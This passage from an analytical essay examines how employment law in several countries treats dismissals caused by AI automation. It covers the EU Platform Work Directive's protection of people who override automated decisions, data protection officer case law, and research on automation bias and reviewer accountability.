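| Australia | Nobody needs to do the job, any required consultation took place, and no redeployment was reasonable | Yes, if others can absorb the remaining duties | Too little evidence on the job and on redeployment |
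| Germany | A business decision that permanently removes the need for the worker, no suitable vacancy, and a fair choice of whom to dismiss | Yes, if the remaining staff can do what is left | No account of who does the remaining work |
| Spain | An economic, technical, organisational or production reason | Disputed when the only aim is to save money | Cost as the only reason |
| Italy | A real reorganisation that removes the post, and no suitable vacancy | Yes | No proof of the reorganisation |
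| US | Usually no reason at all | No reason is needed | Probably none, unless a contract or discrimination law applies |

In the UK, job losses caused by AI fit easily within the legal definition of redundancy. The test under the Employment Rights Act 1996 is whether the business needs fewer employees to do work of a particular kind, even if the amount of work stays the same or grows. Tribunals generally don't judge whether the employer's decision was wise. A British company could therefore make a reviewer redundant even if her reviews caught plenty of errors.

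British employers more often lose over procedure. They should warn staff, consult them while the plan can still change, choose fairly among people who do similar work, and look for other jobs for them in the company. An employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must also consult workforce representatives. If an employee wins only because the procedure was unfair, the tribunal can reduce her compensation to reflect the chance that she would have been dismissed after a fair one. At present an employee normally needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but from January 2027 six months will be enough.

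Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a redundancy is "genuine" only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the person's job because its operational requirements have changed. The explanatory memorandum to the bill gives the example of a new machine that can do the job. A "job" here is a set of duties, so an employer can abolish the post and divide the remaining duties among colleagues. But the redundancy is not genuine if the employer skipped consultation required by an industry award or workplace agreement, or if it could reasonably have found the person other work.

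Australia's High Court took a broad view of that last condition in *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley* (2025). A coal mining company had dismissed employees while contractors kept doing work that the employees could have done. The court held that the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, may consider whether an employer could have used fewer contractors. The ruling could matter to a platform that dismisses its moderators and sends part of their work to outside firms, as the unions allege in the TikTok disputes.

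German law also lets employers decide how to organise their business, and courts reject their decisions only if they are clearly unreasonable or arbitrary. But an employer whose plan amounts to little more than cutting a post must explain in detail what will happen to the work. The remaining staff must be able to do it without excessive hours. The employer must look for a vacancy, including one the person could fill after reasonable retraining. When choosing among comparable employees, it must consider their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability. These rules generally apply to workplaces with more than ten employees.

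If the employees have elected a works council, the employer must consult it before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void. The employer must also inform the council in good time of plans to use AI, and may need its agreement if the software can monitor staff. If the change is large enough, the employer and the council negotiate how to carry it out and what to pay the employees who are worse off as a result. The council usually can't prevent the company from automating, but it can obtain the kind of figures that Zhou's employer never produced.

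A Spanish employer can dismiss someone for "technical" reasons, which the law defines to include changes in the tools of production and which therefore seem to cover AI. But in 2019 a court in Las Palmas ruled that a company had unfairly dismissed an office worker after a software robot took over her debt-collection tasks. The judge held that automating to cut costs did not justify the dismissal without some other reason. Other Spanish judges need not follow this first-instance decision, but its reasoning is close to that of the Hangzhou court.

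Italy's highest court held in 2016 that a company may reorganise to make more profit, even if it is not in difficulty. In November 2025 the Tribunal of Rome upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose employer was in financial trouble and had begun to use AI tools for part of the work. Wei, also a designer whose employer had turned to AI, won his case, partly because the law was different and partly because his company was creating a design post that he might have filled.

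Most American workers are employed "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The main exceptions are Montana, which requires good cause after a probation period, and workers protected by an individual or union contract. Discrimination law still applies. Federal law also requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, and since 2025 New York has asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed. California's new law against firing decisions made by AI alone would not have helped Zhou, because it concerns who makes the decision, not the reason for the dismissal.

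Partial automation can therefore strengthen an employer's case for dismissal in one country and weaken it in another. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the work of each of ten reviewers, so that seven could do the rest. In the UK, this is evidence that the business needs three fewer reviewers. In China, each of the ten can argue that her contract can still be performed because 70 percent of her work remains.

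### The bank that misjudged its voice bot

Even countries that accept automation as a reason for redundancy require that the work has actually disappeared. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer customers' calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the matter to the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that the jobs were not redundant and that its first assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank or leave.

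The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. If an average call takes five minutes, 2,000 calls take about 167 hours, which is a week's work for four or five people. The calls would have had to average about 50 minutes each to account for 45 full-time jobs. The bank may have expected other savings too, but it didn't defend the cuts on that basis.

The workers in these customer-service jobs were not checking an AI's decisions, and no tribunal ruled on the dispute, because the bank conceded first. But an employer can easily make the same mistake with reviewers if it looks only at the share of cases the AI settles.

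### What the employer should do and be able to prove

The travel insurer from the earlier examples has ten reviewers and calculated that it needs about seven. That calculation is a reason to start the process, but the insurer made it before the change, and a tribunal will want to know what happened afterwards.

The insurer should first let the AI run for several months and record how long people spend on the remaining work. It should then temporarily assign three reviewers to other work. If the seven-person estimate was right, overtime should be low and the backlog steady. This trial costs three salaries for a few months, which is much cheaper than rehiring people who have found other jobs, and it provides evidence from actual work rather than a spreadsheet.

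The insurer should then write down its reason for the cuts before it speaks to anyone, and give the same reason at every later stage. Zhou's employer appears to have cited the economy in January and AI at arbitration. Even if both reasons were true, the change would make a tribunal suspicious. The insurer should also check what it has told regulators. If it has said that people carefully consider every medical claim, it can't easily tell a tribunal that this work no longer exists.

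The insurer should consult the reviewers before making its decision. It should show them the task records and the workload estimate, because they are most likely to notice if appeals have been left out. It should write down their objections and its answers. If the estimate allows ten minutes for a claim involving a bankrupt airline, and a reviewer points out that such claims take a whole morning, the insurer should correct the estimate.

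Next, the employer should look for alternatives to dismissal. Some reviewers may want to leave with severance or work fewer hours. Others could audit the claims the AI settles or test new versions of it. The employer should put the duties, pay, hours and training for any new job in writing and give the reviewer time to answer. An audit job at the same €3,000 a month with four weeks' training is a serious offer, but a general office job at €1,800 is a 40 percent pay cut, the same as the one Zhou refused.

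The insurer should choose whom to dismiss only then, using criteria it set beforehand. Speed alone is a poor criterion, because a reviewer may be fast by approving everything. Results from seeded-error tests are better, but they are too imprecise to separate reviewers with similar scores. In Germany the insurer would also have to apply the statutory social criteria.

| What a tribunal may ask | Useful records | How an employer got it wrong |
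|---|---|---|
| What does the AI now do? | Task lists from before and after, system logs, error rates | Zhou's employer relied on oral statements |
| How much work is left? | Hours per task, backlog, overtime, use of contractors | Commonwealth Bank offered overtime while cutting jobs, according to the union |
| Did the employer consult in time? | Dated notes, the figures it shared, staff objections and its answers | Wei's employer discussed only severance |
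| Could the person have learned the new work? | Training offered, cost, length and results | Wei's employer offered no training in design with AI |
| Was there another suitable job? | Vacancies, written offers with pay, and the person's reply | Zhou's employer offered 40 percent less pay |

Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told Sixth Tone that Chinese courts will now check whether circumstances really changed, whether the employer negotiated fairly without imposing a large pay cut or demotion, and whether it tried to train or reassign the worker. She represented the winning side, so she has some reason to read the ruling broadly. But a careful employer in most of Europe or Australia should be doing the last two anyway.

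### Who should bear the cost

The usual argument for making employers pay is that they choose when to automate and keep most of the savings. A worker can't prevent the change and can rarely insure against it. Shi, the Hangzhou judge, told Zhang and colleagues that using AI to cut costs is a business decision, and that capital and employees should share the gains from technology. Reviewers such as Zhou have a further claim. His corrections helped improve the models that later took over checking, so his employer profited from his expertise after it stopped paying for it.

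Part of this argument applies too broadly. A company that closes an unprofitable shop also makes a choice, and the shop worker loses her income too. It is not obvious why she should get less than someone replaced by software. Zhou's employer had also paid him for his corrections, although few people who took such a job in 2022 would have asked for a higher salary to cover the risk that the work would make them unnecessary.

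A better argument is that dismissal costs make employers check their figures. Commonwealth Bank backed down because its staff had a union that could question the call numbers and take the dispute to a tribunal. An employer that can dismiss people at no cost has little reason to check first whether the AI can do their work. If it can't, customers and the remaining staff suffer much of the harm.

But expensive dismissals make employers more reluctant to hire. A company that expects AI to take over checking in two years may give the work to a contractor from the start, whose staff may have less protection. A new competitor that never employed reviewers has no dismissal costs, so these fall only on the companies that created the jobs. Strict rules can also encourage employers to conceal AI's role by citing a vague restructuring.

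Some people would therefore spread the cost more widely. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of a Chinese technology company and a member of the national legislature, has proposed a government-led insurance programme for people who lose work to AI, The Star reports. It could cover people whose employer has gone bankrupt, and contractors if the government included them. But if general taxes funded it, employers would have less reason to avoid layoffs. American unemployment insurance partly solves this problem by requiring higher contributions from employers that lay off more people.

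Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher quoted by Xu, argues that China's rule on major changes was made for external shocks and fits AI badly. Yin thinks negotiating a transfer is not the best answer when the problem is outdated skills, and that the law should push companies to train people continuously. Training would have suited Wei, who could have learned to design with AI, but it would help less when a team of ten reviewers has work for only seven.

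The case is strongest for requiring early consultation, a real search for other work, and severance that both sides can calculate in advance. Employers can plan for these costs, which don't depend on whether they blame AI or a weak economy for the dismissal. A rule under which automation almost never justifies a dismissal is harder to defend, because it makes dismissal so expensive that employers have a reason to keep reviewers who approve files all day without protecting anyone from the AI's mistakes.

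## Job protection and the reviewer's power to object

Making dismissal expensive doesn't by itself make a reviewer more willing to overrule the AI. The law can protect her post by making it hard to abolish, or her function by forbidding the employer to punish her for overruling the AI. The Hangzhou ruling concerned the protection of a post.

Protecting a reviewer's power to object bears directly on oversight in a way that protecting her job does not. Suppose Marta's lender promises never to abolish her job, but her manager gives her the worst shifts when he thinks she overrules the AI too often. Her job is secure, yet she has a reason to approve decisions she doubts. Now suppose the lender never holds an objection against her, but closes her team next year because it no longer needs the reviews. She loses her income, but approving bad decisions would not have saved her job, so the closure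 gave her no reason to approve them.

Protecting a reviewer's post can still help indirectly, because an employer that needs no reason to dismiss people can easily disguise a reprisal as a reorganisation. It can also remove a reason to invent problems, since a reviewer who expects to lose her job once she stops finding errors may start changing correct decisions.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

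The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, protects the role of some people who oversee algorithms. It applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise work through apps and use software to assign jobs, set pay or block accounts.

Article 10 requires these platforms to oversee their automated systems and, at least every two years, to evaluate how individual decisions affect the people who work through them, with workers' representatives involved. The platform must provide enough staff for both tasks. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. If they find that a decision infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing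 the system or switching it off. A person must also make every decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract.

Protection from dismissal would achieve little without the other requirements. Suppose a platform considers suspending 200 drivers a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 50 hours a day, which is enough work for about seven people. If the platform employs only three, they have less than seven minutes per driver, however secure their jobs are. The directive doesn't define "sufficient" staff, so a platform should base the number on measured review times.

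The wording leaves some doubt about the scope of the protection. Article 10 protects overseers "where they exercise their functions", but recital 47, which explains the article's purpose, uses "for exercising their functions". The first phrase could mean that a platform may not dismiss anyone who holds the role, while the second suggests that it may not dismiss someone because of how she carried it out. The narrower reading is more likely, since the EU's highest court has interpreted a similar rule for data protection officers that way. Under that reading, a platform could still close an oversight post it didn't need, as long as enough overseers remained and the closure was not a reprisal.

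### Who is covered and who is left out

The protection applies to anyone the platform has charged with oversight and evaluation. The article doesn't require that person to be an employee, and it prohibits "dismissal or its equivalent", which probably includes ending a freelancer's contract. It is less clear whether the protection applies if the platform hires an outside firm and that firm dismisses the overseer. The directive's rules on intermediaries protect people who do platform work, not overseers.

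Platforms must also give workers a contact person who can discuss a decision with them. Article 11 requires this person to have competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention protection from dismissal. A contact person who tells a driver that the software was wrong may therefore have less protection than a colleague who finds the same mistake in an evaluation.

Overseers also lack a procedural advantage that the directive gives to platform workers. If a driver can show facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights under the directive, the platform usually has to prove that it had another reason. Regulators can fine a platform for breaching Article 10, up to the GDPR's highest limit, but none of that money goes to an overseer who has lost her job.

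Article 10 doesn't cover most of the reviewers discussed so far. Marta's lender and the travel insurer don't organise platform work, and a TikTok moderator reviews users' posts, not decisions about platform workers. Article 26 of the AI Act will apply to more employers and requires competent overseers with authority and support, but it doesn't protect those overseers from dismissal. Whistleblowing laws may protect a reviewer who reports that a system breaks the law, but overruling a doubtful decision usually doesn't count as such a report.

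Some companies that don't think of themselves as platforms may be covered. The law firm Littler notes that the definition is broad, including any service that customers request, that works at least partly online, that depends on organising individuals' paid work, and that uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A cleaning agency that assigns jobs through an app could meet all four conditions.

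### Only four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver count cited by the Hungarian news site 444. EUobserver journalist Stawiska (2026) adds in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that unions expect some other countries to weaken existing labour laws. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not yet published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

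The delay matters to overseers because a directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it against a private employer until national law contains the right. Courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and Human Rights Watch points out that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for adopting the EU's rules on whistleblowers late.

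Article 10 requires platforms to involve workers' representatives in the evaluations, but Littler reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council. Overseers there may have no elected representatives to turn to when the platform ignores their findings.

### How far the law protects data protection officers

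Data protection officers are the closest comparison, because courts have already ruled on their dismissals. An officer checks whether an organisation follows data protection law. The GDPR requires one at public authorities and at companies whose main activities include monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. An officer has to tell an employer things it may not want to hear, as a reviewer does, but unlike a reviewer she advises on whole systems and usually can't overturn a decision herself.

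Article 38(3) of the GDPR forbids an organisation to instruct its data protection officer on how to perform her tasks, or to dismiss or penalise her for performing them. The CJEU explained the scope of this protection in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). A German company had dismissed its officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, about five months after she took on the role, because it planned to outsource both functions. German law allows a company to dismiss such an officer only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice, and the lower courts held that restructuring was not such a reason. The company's appeal raised the question of whether EU law permits such strong protection.

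The court held that it does. Article 38(3) protects only the officer's "functional independence" and doesn't regulate the employment relationship as a whole. Each country may add protection for the post, as German law does, provided this doesn't undermine the GDPR. It would do so if an employer had to keep an officer who was no longer qualified or didn't carry out her tasks properly. In a country without added protection, a company could probably outsource the role to save money, but not to get rid of an officer who kept objecting.

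The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) sets another limit on job protection. FC was his company's data protection officer and also chaired its works council. The company removed him as officer at the request of the state data protection authority, arguing that the two roles conflicted. The court held that national law may not keep an officer in place if a conflict of interests prevents him from acting independently. Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO’s Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023) explains that a conflict can arise if an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. He would then be checking his own decisions. By the same reasoning, an organisation shouldn't ask the person who set an AI's confidence threshold to judge whether that threshold is safe.

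A right not to be dismissed for a particular reason does little to protect an employee who has to prove what the employer was thinking. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a May 2024 case in which a Brussels court instead made the employer prove its reason. The employee was both data protection officer and head of information security, and his employer said it had dismissed him for poor performance unrelated to data protection. It couldn't prove this because its complaints didn't separate the two roles. Belgian law set no compensation for this kind of dismissal, so the court awarded the three months' salary he had asked for.

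The same court rejected his claim that the dismissal was manifestly unreasonable, because the complaints about his conduct and skills had an objective basis. An employer with protected reviewers could face the same difficulty, because if reviewing is a person's whole job, almost any criticism of her work concerns the protected function. The employer would need evidence of poor work that doesn't depend on how often she disagreed with the AI, such as repeated failure to open files or a catch rate far below her colleagues' on the same seeded errors.

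### Whether accountable people catch more errors

The case for protecting reviewers' jobs assumes that they would object more often and more accurately if they had less to fear. Most of the relevant experiments test a slightly different claim, that people check a machine more carefully when they are held accountable for the result.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment on how a machine's advice changes people's attention. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit, and half had a computer aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were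 always right and the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with about 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) added accountability to this kind of task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both types. So it matters what employers hold reviewers accountable for. A reviewer who has to explain only her daily output has little reason to check more carefully.

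Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable. Accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Later results are also mixed. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, participants who expected to justify their strategy took longer and did worse on their own part of a task, while their AI partners did better. In a hiring experiment, people who learned about the system's errors checked its advice more thoroughly, but telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most accountability research has studied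 people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little has studied automation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An employer can therefore discourage objections without threatening anyone, for example by letting reviewers approve with one click but requiring a page of reasons to overrule the AI. Asking for an equally short reason in both cases would remove that difference in effort.

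None of these experiments compared people with and without job protection, so they provide no direct evidence that protection raises the catch rate.

### Targets, outsourcing and fear of reprisal

Managers of Polish employment advisers reportedly discouraged them from overriding the system. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the families' complaint alleges that the company told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict estimated, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from that target. If that is true, a clinician who thought a patient needed another week of care risked her job by giving it. No court has ruled on the allegation, and neither account measures how many wrong decisions went uncorrected because of the pressure.

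Outsourcing may also weaken a reviewer's position, because a platform that dislikes a contractor's findings can end the contract without dismissing anyone itself, and the contractor knows this. The TikTok unions complained about the working conditions of contractors' staff, but the disputes produced no comparison of how often in-house and outsourced moderators overrule the software.

Even without such evidence, a simple calculation shows how reprisals could matter. Suppose Marta thinks a decision has a probability *q* of being wrong. An objection brings her one unit of trouble from her manager. If she approves an error and someone finds out, she is in ten units of trouble, but only one missed error in five ever comes to light. Approving then costs her an average of

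*q* × 0.2 × 10 = 2*q*

so she objects only if *q* is above 50 percent. With the earlier costs of €500 for a missed error and €100 for a wrong correction, the lender would want her to change any decision with

*q* × 500 > (1 − *q*) × 100

or *q* above about 17 percent. Between 17 and 50 percent, she approves decisions that the lender would be better off changing.

The lender could halve the trouble an objection causes the reviewer, or audit enough files to uncover twice as many missed errors. Either would lower her threshold for objecting to 25 percent. Doing both would lower it to 12.5 percent, and she would object slightly too often. Protection is only one way to change her behaviour, and too much of it can increase false corrections. Protection also won't lead a reviewer to object if she never reads the file, because she has no doubts to act on.

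An employer with a large team could test the effect of job protection directly by giving a random half of its reviewers a written guarantee that no objection made in good faith will count against them. It could then compare the share of deliberately planted errors that each half catches. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 50 percent, it would need about 385 planted errors in each half, and more if a few reviewers handled most of them. Reviewers would also have to believe the guarantee, which may take months.

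### Protected and effective are different things

Job protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reviewer to be effective. In the table, "protected" means the employer could not lawfully dismiss the reviewer merely for disagreeing with the AI.

| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected** | Swedish radiologists in the MASAI trial prevented many of the AI's false alarms | Michigan state employees took part in thousands of wrong fraud findings by MiDAS |
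| **Unprotected** | Online volunteers in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were more accurate than the AI on the statements it was least sure about | Polish employment advisers had too little time to question the algorithm |

General employment rules, rather than a special rule for overseers, protected the radiologists and the Michigan staff. Swedish employers and the state of Michigan normally need a good reason to dismiss permanent staff. Polish law also requires a reason for dismissing permanent employees, but this did not protect the Polish advisers' power to object. Their managers had made approval part of the job, so an adviser who overruled the algorithm could be disobeying an instruction.

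These cases differ in almost every other way, so they can't show how much job protection contributed. The radiologists had years of training and a scan to look at. The volunteers had no manager who would mind if they disagreed with the AI, and they did well only on a well-chosen group of cases.

The right response depends on why the review fails. A legal guarantee would probably have changed little for the Polish advisers if their workload had stayed the same. If the Michigan staff had no way to hear from the people they accused, job security couldn't have helped them work out who was lying. An employer whose reviewers are effective but unprotected should guarantee their jobs before they need it, because one dismissal after an unwelcome objection could stop the rest of the team from objecting.

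### Whether protection preserves useless review

One objection is that job protection can preserve review that exists in name only. An organisation might cite its protected reviewers as proof that its system is safe. Green has a similar fear that agencies use human oversight to make flawed algorithms acceptable. The reviewers may then defend the arrangement because it pays their wages, even if they catch nothing. In *Leistritz*, the court mentioned a similar concern among some German legal scholars, who thought that strong protection put economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time once appointed.

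This objection applies mainly to protecting the post. A rule that protects only the function lets the employer end reviews that tests have shown to be useless, as long as no other law requires them and the employer follows the normal redundancy procedure. The rulings on data protection officers also leave room to remove someone who can't or won't do the job. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a reviewer who has often objected can claim that any dismissal is a reprisal. Employers can reduce that risk by deciding how they will test reviews, and what result would end them, before anyone makes an unwelcome objection.

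Another objection is that human reviewers may take the blame for a system's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, even though a light on the control panel had led them to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

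A protected reviewer could end up in the same position. Her authority to override makes her look responsible for every decision she approves, even if she had only one minute to read the file. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shift attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape a person's judgment, even when that person remains formally responsible for the decision. Protection from dismissal wouldn't remove that influence. It also wouldn't stop an injured customer from suing her or a prosecutor from charging her, because it binds only the employer.

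Removing the reviewer's job protection wouldn't help, because she would face the same blame with less power to refuse. It would be better to match her responsibility to what she could do. She should be able to mark a file as "not properly reviewed" when she lacks the time or documents, and the decision should then wait or go to someone else. If a manager releases the decision anyway, the record should show the manager's name. She would still have to answer for a file that she had time to read but approved without opening.
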